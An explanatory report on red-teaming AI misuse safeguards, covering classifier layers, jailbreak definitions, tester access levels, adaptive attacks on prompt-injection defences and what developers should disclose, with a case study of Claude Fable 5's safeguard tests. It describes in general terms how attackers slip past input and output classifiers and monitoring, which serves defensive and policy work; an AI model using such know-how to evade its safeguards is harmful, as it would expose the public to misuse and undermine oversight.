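# Testing AI safeguards by attack: what to disclose, how to document attacks and how long to test

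## Safeguards, jailbreaks and what a test can claim

A safeguard is a technical or access measure meant to stop users from getting harmful help from an AI system, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or working code for a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the system that gets past its safeguards. To find jailbreaks before criminals do, developers attack their own systems or allow outsiders to try, a practice called red-teaming. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace the name to the US military, which by the 1960s was using "red teams" to model the behaviour of the Soviet Union.

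The results of these attacks now influence whether a model goes on sale, and they can also lead to its withdrawal. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led to US export controls, and its developer, Anthropic, suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully immune to jailbreaks. A test therefore cannot show that a safeguard will always hold, only what particular testers achieved with the means and time they had. The value of a claim about a test depends largely on how well it describes who the testers were, what means they had, how long they tried and what resulted.

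### How a request passes through a guarded system

Commercial chat systems usually put several safeguards in a row, on the theory that an attacker who gets past one will run into the next.

Account checks come first and assess the user rather than the text. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who verifies identities so that a banned user cannot simply open a new account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a graded approach, in which the Astra model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Such checks catch known or suspicious users but do little to stop an unknown user with a clean record.

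The request then goes to an input classifier. A safety classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic trains them. Staff write down which kinds of content to allow and which to forbid (recipes for mustard are allowed, recipes for mustard gas are not), and a language model generates thousands of examples of each. An input classifier blocks openly dangerous requests before the main model answers, but it can miss a request whose purpose becomes clear only in the reply. It also blocks some innocent requests, partly by design. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but look close to what the company prohibits, and it calls this buffer a safety margin.

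The next safeguard is the model itself, which the developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals deal with plain requests that the classifier let through, but they can be weak against jailbreaks. When Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no classifiers, the model refused only 14% of them. Adding classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The set included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 14% figure doesn't measure how the model handled ordinary requests.

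An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. It catches harmful content that no earlier layer was designed to detect. But attackers can get the model to phrase an answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who has not seen the question, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The team therefore built a classifier that reads the question and answer together, which roughly halved the rate at which human attackers found serious holes.

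Monitoring continues after the conversation ends. Staff and automated tools look for patterns of misuse that a single exchange wouldn't reveal, such as one account that keeps setting off the classifiers. In the design that Clymer and colleagues sketch, the developer suspends such an account, then issues a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases reports the user to the police. The developer also adds newly found jailbreaks to the classifiers' training data every 24 hours. Monitoring catches repeated misuse and shortens the time a jailbreak keeps working, but only after the model has given the first harmful answer.

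Real systems use variations of this plan. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists defences at other points, including rewriting the user's prompt to neutralise it, steering the model while it composes, and having a second model revise the answer. The system that Cunningham and colleagues finally recommend starts with a detector that monitors the main model's internal activity and needs very little compute. It passed about 5.5% of traffic on to a classifier that needs more. "The safeguard" can therefore mean any one of these layers or the whole stack, and testing a single layer reveals little about the stack, or vice versa.

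### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Suppose a bakery chain runs a cooking assistant that is meant to discuss anything except the chain's forty secret cake recipes. A jailbreak is universal if one way of asking works for nearly all forty recipes, and narrow if it works for only one. Anthropic adds a third kind, the minor jailbreak, which reaches only the safety margin, meaning material the assistant blocks out of caution. At the bakery, that could be general advice on oven temperatures.

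Universal jailbreaks are widely considered more worrying than narrower ones, because a person planning real harm usually needs answers to many questions. There is no agreed standard for how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as universal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has the broadest wording, which extends the idea to requests in unrelated domains.

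| Source | What makes a jailbreak universal |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | It works consistently on a majority of the target questions in one domain |
| Anthropic, 2025 contests | It obtains detailed answers to every question set: ten in one contest, eight in another |
| Anthropic, 2026 post on Fable 5 | It unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours |
| Clymer and colleagues | A mechanical rewording of any question gets the answer that unrestricted access would give |
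| CNAS | The same added text works on many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains |

A technique that gets answers to six of eight test questions is universal under the majority rule but not under the rule of the 2025 contests. Two developers could both report "no universal jailbreaks" even if one had seen far worse attacks than the other, so the claim is meaningful only when the report states the threshold.

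### What the tester sees, and whether the attack adapts

Testers also differ in how much of the system they can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and sees only the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. With white-box access, the tester can see all the internals, including the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and can retrain the model. At the bakery, a black-box tester types questions and reads replies. A grey-box tester also sees the score the cake classifier gave each message, and a white-box tester has a copy of the classifier and its design documents.

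*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, the lowest level, as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information about the system and time to work on it. That time can be very short, as when two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

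The labels are not quite standard either. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call access black-box even when the attacker can see the model's output probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues would class as grey-box. It is safer to describe in the test report what the tester saw.

A fixed attack set is a list of known jailbreaks that the tester runs unchanged against each system. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts for the safeguard under test. For example, a tester who tries 200 jailbreaks from last year's internet forums on the cooking assistant is running a fixed set. The attack becomes adaptive if the tester notices that the assistant refuses requests about butter more readily than requests about icing, and uses that difference to design the next attempt.

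Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods tuned to it. The success rate rose above 90% for most of them. Several of the defences targeted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, add markers or reminders to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Ready-made attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers attacked each defence in isolation and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results do not show how long a layered commercial system would last against an ordinary criminal. But they do show that a good score on a fixed list of attacks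 is poor evidence of robustness. Fixed lists are still useful for checking that old vulnerabilities stay fixed, and OpenAI uses its earlier jailbreaks in this way.

### The five parts of a test claim

Feffer and colleagues reviewed six public red-teaming exercises and a large body of research, and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. They warned that red-teaming comes close to "security theater" when people treat it as the answer to every safety concern. They proposed a long list of questions for anyone planning such an exercise. To judge a claim that someone tested a safeguard, a reader needs to know five of the things on that list: the exact system, the harm to be prevented, the attacker's skill and access, the effort spent, and what counted as a successful attack.

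A claim about safeguards should give the model version, the date of the test and the safeguard layers that were switched on, because a model's name does not identify the system tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) presents the two as one model with different levels of safeguards. Safeguards can also change while the name stays the same. An update described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cut by about 85% the cases in which Fable 5 handed a biology question to a weaker model, so a July test of those safeguards describes a system that users no longer had by late August. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing one layer, account bans, separately from the others, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less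 time looking for jailbreaks. In their scheme, the testers keep working, and each ban they would have received adds hours to their recorded time.

A safeguard test needs a more specific definition of the harm to be prevented than "misuse". In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute advises developers to turn a usage policy into a testable requirement and to name the attackers they have in mind. For Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of the cyber activities that its classifiers should and should not stop. They should block ransomware and allow debugging, and they do not cover ordinary fraud. Without such a list, a tester who gets the model to write a scam letter cannot tell whether the safeguards failed.

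Attackers' skill and access can reverse a test's result. Clymer and colleagues explicitly build their argument around a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, found no single technique that got one of their systems to answer all the target questions. They add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools. A reader who knew only the bounty result would badly overestimate the system's resistance to jailbreaks.

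Hours of effort can be measured in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues give some times as the attackers reported them and estimate others from server logs in five-minute blocks. A claim about effort should also state the number of attempts and any use of automation.

Last, testers must state what counted as a break. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after Fable 5's launch and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. Such disputes are hard to settle without a threshold fixed in advance. The threshold has to cover the quality of the answer, because an evasive or garbled answer may get past every classifier and still be useless to the person who wanted it. Jailbreaks often make a model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions in normal use, but 49% and 32.3% under two different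 attacks.

Take, then, a claim of the familiar vague sort: "Our classifiers held up under extensive red-teaming." With the figures that Cunningham and colleagues give for their final system, it becomes:

Bounty participants used prompts to attack the two-stage classifier system meant to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from giving detailed answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that gets answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to more than five of the questions.

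This version is longer and less flattering, but a reader can argue with it and see what it leaves out. "Bounty participants" is still vague, since it could cover both hobbyists and professionals, and adding the dates of the test would help.

OpenAI's post on Astra reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The post names the model and, broadly, the harm, but does not say who wrote the jailbreaks, whether anyone adapted them to Astra, how much effort went into them, or how harmful the answers were in the other 8.5% of cases. OpenAI promised more detail in the system card. Without that detail, the figures support little more than a comparison between two models on one private set of prompts.

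### Why disclosure is contested

The five parts can be stated in a paragraph, but checking them requires the test questions, the grading rules, the design of the classifiers and perhaps the successful attacks. Developers, evaluators and governments disagree on how much of this should be public.

Charnock and colleagues argue that fuller access lets independent evaluators verify a company's safety claims and makes it harder for the company to publish only its best runs. They also warn that knowledge of a classifier's weak points would help attackers if it leaked, and that technical details can reveal designs competitors would like to copy. They think controlled access and legal agreements can probably contain these risks, at least when a developer deals with a few chosen evaluators. The risks are harder to contain when the details are published to everyone. The AI Security Institute takes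 a middle position, in which commercially sensitive details need not go to every party and the public may get a redacted version of the argument that the safeguards are sufficient.

Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises, and the organisers of only three published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. Organisers withheld the specifics where the subject was national security. The dispute is over how much a developer can withhold before outsiders have to take its word for the result.

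## What developers should publish about their safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* how a developer should evaluate its safeguards and write up the result. The five-step procedure produces documents that others can check, and the paper comes with a template of questions for the developer to answer. AISI drew on its own tests of commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and consulted developers about the principles.

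### From a usage policy to a written argument

The developer first turns its usage policy into testable requirements for specified types of attacker. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". The developer should also state its assumptions. The bakery chain with the forty secret recipes might require that its assistant not give any customer a complete recipe, assuming that no employee is helping the customer. A tester can try to show that the assistant fails this requirement, and a reader can see that the requirement does not cover a rival baker who has an employee's help.

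The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use, which AISI sorts into three groups. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep dangerous people away from the system. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective over time, for example by adding new jailbreaks to a classifier's training data.

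These groups fail in different ways. A clever prompt can defeat a system safeguard, while someone with a stolen account can get past an access safeguard. Maintenance can fail when staff stop looking for new jailbreaks, without anyone outside noticing. A developer that reports only on its classifiers therefore leaves out much of what its safety claim depends on.

AISI leaves protection against model theft out of this plan. This matters because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without its classifiers or account checks. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that a determined and well-resourced state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

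AISI accepts several types of evidence, including red-teaming of all the safeguards together or of single components, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. It wants third parties to gather evidence or assess the developer's evidence. Gathering is the stronger role, because an outsider who only reviews the developer's files cannot easily see which attacks nobody tried.

The developer must also plan to repeat the assessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was good enough at launch. The bakery might rerun its tests every month and whenever a new jailbreak appears online.

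Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a full example of such an argument. AISI sees value in showing the justification to outside critics, but does not specify in its summary of the principles what the redacted public version should keep.

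### Who should see what

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes a way to divide information among audiences in its *Issue Brief* on evaluations of what models can do in biology. Under this proposal, a detail reaches a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't help anyone cause harm and won't draw attention to a way of doing so.

Under this scheme, the public learns the research question, the general method, the testers' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations. Full threat models and detailed methods go only to trusted networks, which include government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers. Specific vulnerabilities are shared only with those who need them to make decisions, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security bodies. The results can change who should see a piece of information. For example,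 developers would normally name the model they tested, but the Forum advises against naming it if the test exposed a serious flaw that others could exploit.

The scheme applies only partly to safeguards. A working jailbreak belongs in the private tier. Hours of effort can be public, since the Forum suggests that developers could publish the hours spent enhancing a model's performance even when they withhold the techniques. But none of the tiers covers false refusals, a list of safeguard layers, or changes made after a test.

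The Forum advises developers not to publish findings that point to an exploitable vulnerability until they have fixed it. If developers applied this rule strictly to safeguards, they could publish every attack that failed and withhold those that worked, which would make their safeguards look stronger than they are. A better rule for safeguards is to withhold the method but disclose that the attack succeeded, what kind of harm it enabled and how much effort it took. The table applies this rule to six items that a useful account should contain.

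| Item | Public | Vetted evaluators | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered and not covered | Categories to block, allow and leave out, with examples | Test tasks and grading rules | Full threat models for the gravest harms |
| Layers in place | Type and purpose of each layer, for each product | Design documents, thresholds and classifier scores | The same, before release |
| Test effort and results | Who tested what, for how long, with what result | Transcripts, including successful attacks | Attacks that bear on national security |
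| False refusals | Rates by subject and product | The harmless test prompts | Nothing further |
| Known weaknesses | Harm reached, effort needed, whether fixed | The method, under a confidentiality agreement | The method at once, if the harm is grave |
| Changes since testing | Date and purpose of each change, and which results it affects | Old and new versions to compare | Prompt notice of fixes for serious jailbreaks |

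### Harms covered and not covered

The July 2026 list that Anthropic published for Fable 5's cyber classifiers sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- **High-risk dual uses** include penetration testing, in which a security professional breaks into a system with its owner's permission. The classifiers should block these too, until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.
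- **Low-risk dual uses** include scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as part of its safety margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as installing security patches, should pass.

Anthropic adds a list of subjects outside the scope of these classifiers, including cheating in games and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets.

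A security firm can use this list to judge whether the model suits its work. A criminal can also use it to learn which subjects the cyber classifiers do not cover, but this helps him only a little, because he could find out by asking the model and because Anthropic notes that separate classifiers block some of those subjects.

One boundary on the list is hard for an outsider to check. Finding a software vulnerability counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and as low-risk if they could. The same request can therefore change category when a competitor releases a better model. This mattered in June, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same ones. A developer that defines harm by comparison should name the models it compares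 against and give the date of the comparison.

Anthropic's examples show how it intends the classifiers to behave, but readers also need measurements of what the classifiers do. The system card includes one from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. It does not report how much of an attack the model had built by then.

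### Layers in place

A list of safeguard layers shows what a test result refers to, but it is not evidence that the layers work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts biological safeguards by function, for example separating those that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from other kinds. The Forum makes no claim about which combination works best, because researchers are still learning how to measure resistance to new attacks.

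For Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic uses a detector followed by a classifier, much like the system that Cunningham and colleagues recommended. In the web and mobile apps, Anthropic sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a stated category, unless they choose to fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also monitors for misuse after the event and keeps customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks.

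An attacker could learn most of this himself, because the system notifies him when it blocks a request. Some design details are more revealing. Anthropic weighted its classifiers' training data towards long agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with software tools, because it considers these the route to widespread abuse. An attacker might infer that single questions get less attention. The same detail helps readers interpret AISI's tests, in which red-teamers obtained single answers much sooner than long chains of actions. It seems worth publishing, but the exact score at which a classifier blocks a message would help attackers much more than readers.

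The account should cover each product separately. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting on every major deployment, since a developer may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms. For example, on a set of harmful single questions, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 98.5% of the time in Anthropic's chat product and 96.9% of the time when developers connected to it directly with no further instructions.

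The developer's own staff may use yet another version, and an account that covers only the public product would omit this internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies report on the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of models they run internally, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each category.

### Test effort and results

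On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government, AISI, private organisations and internal teams had red-teamed the safeguards "for thousands of hours in total", and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. At launch, it had instead cited an external bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*.

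The system card contains much more, including results that neither summary mentions:

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some multi-step attacks; no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
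| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five seeking a universal jailbreak | One attack on a Firefox vulnerability and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers; model not stated | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |
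| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed; uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request succeeded |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

The table changes the meaning of the headline figure because it shows that the 1,000 hours were spent attacking a different model, Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards. The classifier was the same, but the detector in front of it was a version trained for Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges this difference and lists other limits. Bounty participants could not connect their own software to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and real attackers can too.

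AISI's result is the least favorable in the card and probably the most informative, because skilled testers attacked the launch version of the safeguards. AISI warned against using the hours it spent to compare robustness, since it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks in a short testing window. Its work was still under way when Fable 5 went on sale.

The partner's perfect score deserves less weight because it came from 30 publicly known jailbreaks and single requests. Nasr and colleagues found that weak defences can look strong on fixed tests of this kind. The automated attacker's 5% is more persuasive because the same attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with their standard safeguards. Anthropic also chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

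The "thousands of hours" are still hard to reconstruct. The card's robustness section lists roughly 1,000 hours of public bounty work, 20 hours at 10a Labs and about 12 days by teams of unstated size at AISI and Trajectory Labs. In that section, Anthropic gives no hours for its own staff and names no US government tester. The total may well be right, but a reader cannot tell how much of it went into skilled attacks on the product customers received.

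Even so, this table is a far better record than a single percentage such as the one in OpenAI's post on Astra. Publishing it adds little security risk. Attackers learn that determined experts made some progress in days, which may encourage them, but not how the experts did it.

### False refusals

Robustness figures mean little unless the developer also reports how often the safeguards block harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked every message would never let a jailbreak through. GovAI asks developers to publish false-positive rates on benign prompts, measured on benchmarks that all companies share, alongside the rates at which safeguards catch dangerous prompts.

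Fable 5's system card includes such figures for Anthropic's general usage policy. On harmless but sensitive questions in 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model refused 0.01% of the time over a direct connection and 0.49% in the company's chat product. Readers can learn little from these numbers about how the cyber classifiers affect security professionals, because their work makes up only a small part of what the policy covers. Anthropic counted a refusal when the model declined to engage, so a request that Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place may not have counted as one.

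The company's other remarks suggest that its safeguards flag harmless requests more often in cybersecurity. It launched Fable 5 with a larger safety margin than any earlier model, and it wrote in the June statement that many users had complained of overly broad safeguards. The classifier it added at the end of June flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more. Publishing one rate for ordinary programming and another for defensive security work would show customers how often the added protection flags harmless requests in each.

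Attackers gain almost nothing from these rates. The likelier reason for keeping them back is commercial, since a high rate would send customers elsewhere.

### Known weaknesses

A developer can describe a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. In the system card, Anthropic discloses that Fable 5's visible summaries of its reasoning sometimes contained sensitive text that the final answer correctly withheld. Attackers can learn from this where to look, but not what technique to use. Businesses that show the summaries to children learn of the risk, and Anthropic advises them to limit that exposure.

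Anthropic also said it expected the cyber safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This estimate is more useful than an assurance that the safeguards are strong, because experts can prove it wrong. To do so, however, they would need to know whether a jailbreak that works for single questions counts as failure, or only one that completes an entire attack.

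The June statement shows how easily a summary can hide a weakness. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had not even received a report of a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Yet its system card had described AISI's partial success and the Firefox attack by Trajectory Labs. Both documents can be accurate if the statement covered only reports received after launch, or if "harmful result" meant damage to a real victim. Someone who read only the statement would not learn that AISI had found a jailbreak within hours.

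Timing is the difficult part of disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum would let developers share a specific vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. That delay is sensible for the attack method, but 12 months is too long to withhold the existence of a weakness, because customers and governments will have made their decisions about the model by then. Anthropic was more open than the Forum's scheme would require when it published AISI's interim findings while AISI was still trying to extend the attack. The case for greater secrecy is strongest where even the general approach would help an attacker work out the rest, as it might with a simple flaw in a widely used system.

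### Changes since testing

The system card for Fable 5 opens with a log of corrections. On 11 June, two days after release, Anthropic recorded that it had changed how its safeguards against the development of rival AI models behaved, and updated the card's descriptions to match. It also labelled its general results for Fable 5 as a snapshot from early June, because classifiers and standing instructions change more often than models do.

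The classifier that followed the export controls was a larger change. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic did not say how long the centre spent testing or what it tried. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it does not show whether the attacks by AISI or Trajectory Labs would still have worked.

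After a change like this, readers need to know which earlier results still apply. The developer could mark each result as repeated on the new version, expected to hold, or out of date. GovAI also asks developers to report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. An attacker would learn from these labels that an old technique had stopped working, but they would find that out anyway the first time they tried it.

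### What the STREAM standard adds

The most detailed checklist for model reports comes from research on dangerous abilities. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge, after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. A report should state, for example, what threat a test relates to, how graders scored the answers, how well humans did on the same questions and how the developer interpreted the results. It earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later compared three model reports from spring 2025 with these criteria.

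Its first version applies only to benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, and McCaslin and colleagues caution that it is not sufficient for red-teaming. It also measures only the quality of reporting, so a clear report of a badly designed test can score well.

Two of the criteria deal directly with safeguards. One covers which version of the model the developer tested and whether its full safeguards were on. The other covers which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get past them. For full credit, the developer must briefly describe how hard the testers tried, for example in hours, or explain why they did not try. An example of a good answer describes a hypothetical internal team that spends 240 person-hours over six weeks developing its techniques, including 47 ways of jailbreaking the model.

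Those jailbreaks serve a different purpose from a safeguard test. STREAM calls for testers to get past the safeguards so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. A developer could earn full credit for a test in which every jailbreak succeeded. Readers need both kinds of result, and outside evaluators ask for access that would allow both. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, requests versions close to the finished product and versions without safety filters or safety training.

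Several of STREAM's other requirements would suit safeguard tests with little change. Developers should state the number of test items and the uncertainty in the result. The text of Fable 5's card gives neither for the automated attacker's 5% result. Developers should also say before a test which scores would count as reassuring or alarming. Anthropic says how long it expects its classifiers to last but not which finding would have delayed the launch. Finally, developers should report how much time they allowed for studying the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results meant.

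STREAM also covers details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer gives them to an independent body such as AISI, which provides a statement for the public report. The passages in Fable 5's card that quote AISI's findings come close to this. Such a statement can include only what the evaluator is free to disclose, and only evaluators chosen by the developer can scrutinize the details. Wider publication would let many more experts suggest improvements to the tests.

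Companies' promises are looser than any of these schemes. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI as committing to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasons for releasing a model. They quote Anthropic as promising to publish key information about evaluation and deployment, but not sensitive details. Neither quoted promise mentions false refusals or changes made after testing.

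Standards written for safeguards may fill some of these gaps. GovAI wants developers to report how easily attackers can bypass a safeguard and how well the model performs once they have. It also points out that current evaluations focus on safeguards in the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. The robustness tests in Fable 5's card, for example, show how hard it was to get a harmful answer past the refusals and classifiers, but none measures how soon Anthropic's monitoring would have caught someone who succeeded.

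## What outsiders cannot check when the internals are secret

Most outside testers have only black-box access. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a researcher from AISI said that jailbreaking is hard to track from the outside. System cards, academic reports and Twitter posts often conflict. Tracking it is hard partly because one short reply can have many causes.

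### One blocked request

Suppose an outside tester has a new jailbreak for the bakery's cooking assistant. She uses it to ask for the lemon cake recipe, one of the forty secret ones, and the assistant replies, "Sorry, I can't help with that." She wants to report that the safeguards stopped her attack.

An outside tester whose attack fails cannot tell which layer stopped it. The bakery's assistant has an input classifier, a model trained to refuse, and an output classifier, and all three produce the same apology. If the input classifier blocked her message, she has learned nothing about the other two layers. If the output classifier blocked the answer, her jailbreak had got past the input classifier and made the model write out the recipe. The bakery would want to know about that near miss, but in her report it looks the same as an attack blocked by the input classifier.

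Some products do reveal the layer. Fable 5 reveals it to connected software, and Anthropic says the category in a refusal identifies the classifier that caused it.

Nor can she tell how close she came. A classifier typically gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it at or above some threshold. Even if the model itself is willing to answer, the recipe reaches her only when

input score < input threshold, and output score < output threshold.

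If the bakery sets both thresholds at 0.5, a message that scores 0.51 gets the same apology as one that scores 0.99, although a slight rewording might have got the 0.51 message through. A hundred blocked attacks give a success rate of 0% whether they scored 0.51 or 0.99. The outside tester could estimate how far the scores were from the threshold only indirectly, by making many more attempts.

The bakery might also retrain a classifier overnight, which could make her result out of date, and nothing in the reply identifies the version that produced it. A model's name may not identify the version either. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns customers that an alias, a general name that refers to a specific model, can later refer to a different one. The same page says that the safeguards for software connecting directly to OpenAI's models differ from those in Codex, its coding tool.

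Finally, the assistant may have refused because of who was asking, for example if the tester had sent sixty suspicious messages that week. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs extra safety checks either because of the current request or because an account has recently made many requests that look risky. Account checks may then run on every request, even those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology, for no fixed period. Some older versions of the notice mentioned "multiple flags" in the user's conversations. The newer wording mentions only additional safety checks, so a user can't tell from it which trigger applied. Anthropic also uses more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreak attempts, and a tester would see no sign of these in the reply.

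If the bakery has flagged the tester's account, her later results show how the assistant treats a flagged customer. They may be weak evidence of how it would treat a criminal who has just opened an account.

### What more access would reveal

The table's rows list the tester's questions, plus one about single layers, and its columns list the kinds of access she might have. Its last column covers company records, such as logs, change histories and details of how the developer runs the system.

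| Question | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which layer blocked the request? | Only if the product shows it | Yes, with each layer's result | Yes | Yes, if the logs record it |
| How close did it come to passing? | A rough guess after many attempts | Yes, with classifier scores | Yes | Yes, if the logs record scores |
| Will the same version run tomorrow? | No | No | No | Planned changes only |
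| Has the system flagged the account? | Only if the product shows it | Only with a view of the monitoring | No | Yes |
| Would each layer hold alone? | Rarely | Yes, if the tester can switch layers off | Yes | Only as far as the developer has tested |

White-box access leaves two of the questions unanswered. A tester with copies of every classifier can compute any score, but she can't tell from the copies what the bakery will install tomorrow or what its staff have noted about her account.

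Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call the information in the last column "outside-the-box" access, which includes design documents and the developer's own test findings. They want auditors to have both this and white-box access. They argue that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and will miss failures outside those guesses. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that a system has no failures. The auditor also cannot study filters separately from the model they protect, and a developer who knows the auditor's questions can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

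With white-box access, an auditor can use the system's internal calculations to search for weaknesses efficiently, or briefly retrain the model to see whether it has a dormant dangerous ability. Documents help her choose tests that complement the developer's own. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, and that a serious audit needs more than queries.

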